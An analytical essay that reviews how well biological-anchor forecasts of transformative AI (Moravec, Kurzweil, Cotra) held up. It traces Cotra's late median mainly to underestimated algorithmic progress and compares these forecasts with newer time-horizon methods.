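$1,000 did not buy that speed. Reaching it with 16-bit operations takes 20 H100s, the leading AI chip of the time. For 20 to cost $1,000, each would have had to sell for $50, which an owner can earn by renting one out for 25 hours at $2 an hour. Counting 8-bit operations instead would require half as many chips, but each would still have had to sell for $100.

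Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts clearly missed, but the error was about prices. Both asked when brain-sized computing would be cheap. Developers didn't wait for that and have spent many millions of dollars on single training runs. A forecast based on the price of a personal computer can get the hardware exactly right and still misdate AI if someone is willing to pay more.

Kurzweil also extended his price trend decades past human equivalence, predicting that a one-cent computer in 2059 would have ten billion times a brain's power. In about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend wouldn't speed up once machines could design chips. Kurzweil answered that the machines' research was what would keep the trend on track. They were discussing the growth rate, not the estimate of the brain's computing power, and growth rates turned out to be the weakest part of Cotra's forecast.

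### Why Cotra's date looks late

None of the dates Cotra forecast has arrived yet either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026) calls her median of 2052 implausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022. These newer forecasts are also opinions and could all be wrong, but anyone can check whether her inputs matched what has happened since 2020.

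Cotra's date could be too late because the biological figures are too high, or because effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew faster than she assumed. Alexander blames the faster growth, citing John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Actual computation grew 3.6-fold a year rather than the roughly 2.8-fold her total implies, partly because developers let training runs last longer.

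The effect on the date is easy to calculate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon estimate is 10^11 times larger. With growth by a factor g each year, closing that gap takes

years = 11 ÷ log10(g)

which is 19.8 years at 3.6 and 10.7 years at 10.7. The table does the same for all six of Cotra's anchors.

| Anchor | FLOP needed | Growth of 3.6 a year | Growth of 10.7 a year |
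|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2051 | 2037 |

These dates are rough. Cotra's own median is later than the middle column suggests because she assumed growth would slow after 2025, with spending doubling only every two years. The last column assumes recent growth continues for as long as necessary. Crox's fuller calculation gives 2030, but he reran a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Nobody has shown that Cotra's original model would give the same date.

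Correcting only the algorithms moves the medium-horizon date from 2040 to 2032, and correcting only the computation moves it to 2036. But Cotra's forecast of raw computation was close. *Biological Anchors* lists inputs of $1 billion for a developer's spending on a training run in 2025 and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that year, which multiply to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26.

An error in the biological figure could have produced the same gap. With growth of 3.6, the medium-horizon date would also fall to 2031 if the true requirement were about 100,000 times lower than Cotra's estimate. The date alone doesn't show which error caused the gap, but researchers have measured growth since 2020 and found a large error in the growth figure. That error can explain the gap without a biological one, though it doesn't show that the biological figures are right.

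We can also test those figures as effective compute passes them. It has already passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. According to the last column, it should reach the short-horizon anchor in 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2031. If it passes the medium-horizon anchor too without producing transformative AI, the explanation that attributes the error to growth will look much weaker.

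Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems still aren't human-level even though METR finds they can do tasks that take people hours. This mixes up two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model has helped, while METR's is the length of task a trained model can complete. A model trained on short examples might still be able to complete long tasks.

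### What Cotra said about algorithms

Cotra had warned readers about the input that failed, her estimate of algorithmic progress. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote in 2020, and she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component. She started mainly from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. She lengthened it to two or three years because she thought researchers could more easily improve on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than make progress toward transformative AI. She added that others might reasonably shorten it instead.

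Her adjustment accounts for the smaller part of the error, since the study's own rate, 1.7-fold a year, would still have left her well short of 3. Alexander explains the gap by saying that the study measured an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that algorithms have improved much faster at the frontier. When Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she said most of the change came from further thought and discussion, not from events.

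Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra gave core inputs single values instead of ranges, which made the result look too certain. Her model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's median forecast.

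Alexander had missed it in his own test in 2022. He changed several settings in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier, while lower spending, slower economic growth and slower falls in the price of compute made it later. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the model looked less sensitive to its inputs than it was. Varying one input at a time shows which ones the forecast depends on.

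### How to judge the record

Three forecasts are a small sample, and these three aren't independent. They all assume that computing keeps getting cheaper, so if that trend had ended early, all three would have failed. Cotra also took her figure for the brain from Carlsmith, who had considered Moravec's retina method among others.

The forecasts predict different events. Moravec wrote about human equivalence, Kurzweil about the price of hardware, and Cotra about transformative AI. A critic can make a correct forecast look wrong by choosing the definition of the event afterwards, as in the argument over Moravec's predicted date of 2010.

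A forecast can also avoid ever being wrong by giving a wide range. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that human-level AI probably won't exist before supercomputers reach 10^7 operations per second, but probably will by the time they reach 10^19. With speeds doubling every 18 months, that range covers 60 years. Yudkowsky replies that such a wide range is likely to contain the right answer by coincidence.

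Probabilities allow a fairer comparison if there is a rival forecast. Suppose someone in 2020 had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, against Cotra's 10%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the rival forecast by five to one. If it doesn't, the result favours Cotra's by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to one. Neither result would show that either method was worthless.

The record of AI forecasts that don't use biology also matters, because they have often failed. In 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that could still prove right.

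Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters often don't get their dates from the calculation. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of forecasts from AI Impacts and found a poor fit, though the median was 25 years ahead once he dropped all dates after 2100. If a forecaster already has an acceptable date in mind, correcting the brain figure may not change the forecast, because they will adjust another input to compensate. Committing to the inputs before calculating the date partly prevents this.

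Alexander was uneasy in 2022 that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although the anchors differ enormously. The growth table offers an innocent explanation, since the choice of biological quantity affects the date less when compute grows faster. When compute grows 3.6-fold a year, each factor of ten in the requirement adds only 1.8 years, so even a ten-billion-fold disagreement moves the date by only 18 years. At 10.7-fold growth, the same disagreement moves it by less than ten years.

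### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts start from what AI systems do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its August 2026 update on time horizons, coding speed-up (how much faster programmers work with AI) and AI companies' revenue. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that by November the group expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, to begin in 2027, and attributes this estimate to recent progress in automating AI research.

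Revenue is easy to measure, but it can rise because a company finds more customers for the same model. Coding speed-up is closer to the question, since an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, though programming is only part of that research. Time horizons allow an explicit calculation:

months left = doubling time × log2(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

Alexander reports the group's guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months, or roughly 120 to 500 working hours. The table assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest reported rate.

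| Horizon now | If 120 hours are needed | If 500 hours are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (reported for GPT-6 Astra) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 2.4 hours (fitted to OpenAI's research tasks) | 20 months | 28 months |

The starting point moves the date by nearly 15 months, compared with only seven for the guess about the threshold. OpenAI's records support the rate of improvement. Assuming METR's usual slope, the rise in success between March and October implies that the horizon on real research tasks doubled every 3.3 to 4 months. Performance on benchmarks and on real work seems to differ much more in level than in rate of improvement.

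This calculation doesn't use biological quantities. Its threshold is an amount of human working time, which comes from observing people at work, not from measuring brains. Models descended from Cotra's, such as Davidson's, still use biological quantities to help estimate how much computation AI will require.

The switch to time horizons has made forecasts easier to check, because a time-horizon forecast can be proved wrong within months. But the horizon curve doesn't account for chips or money, so it can't be used to predict when either will run out, as a compute model can. If training runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the largest run in 2030 will take 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That run would cost about $190 billion at Cotra's assumed prices, and a forecaster can ask whether anyone would pay that much.

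Compute figures alone are enough for that warning. Comparison with the brain adds an estimate of how much computation AI needs to match humans, and this estimate doesn't depend on the record of AI systems. Moravec could make one in 1988, when no program could do enough human work to have a useful time horizon. Such an estimate would matter again if the current trend in time horizons stalled, because a forecaster with only that trend couldn't estimate how much more computation AI would need.
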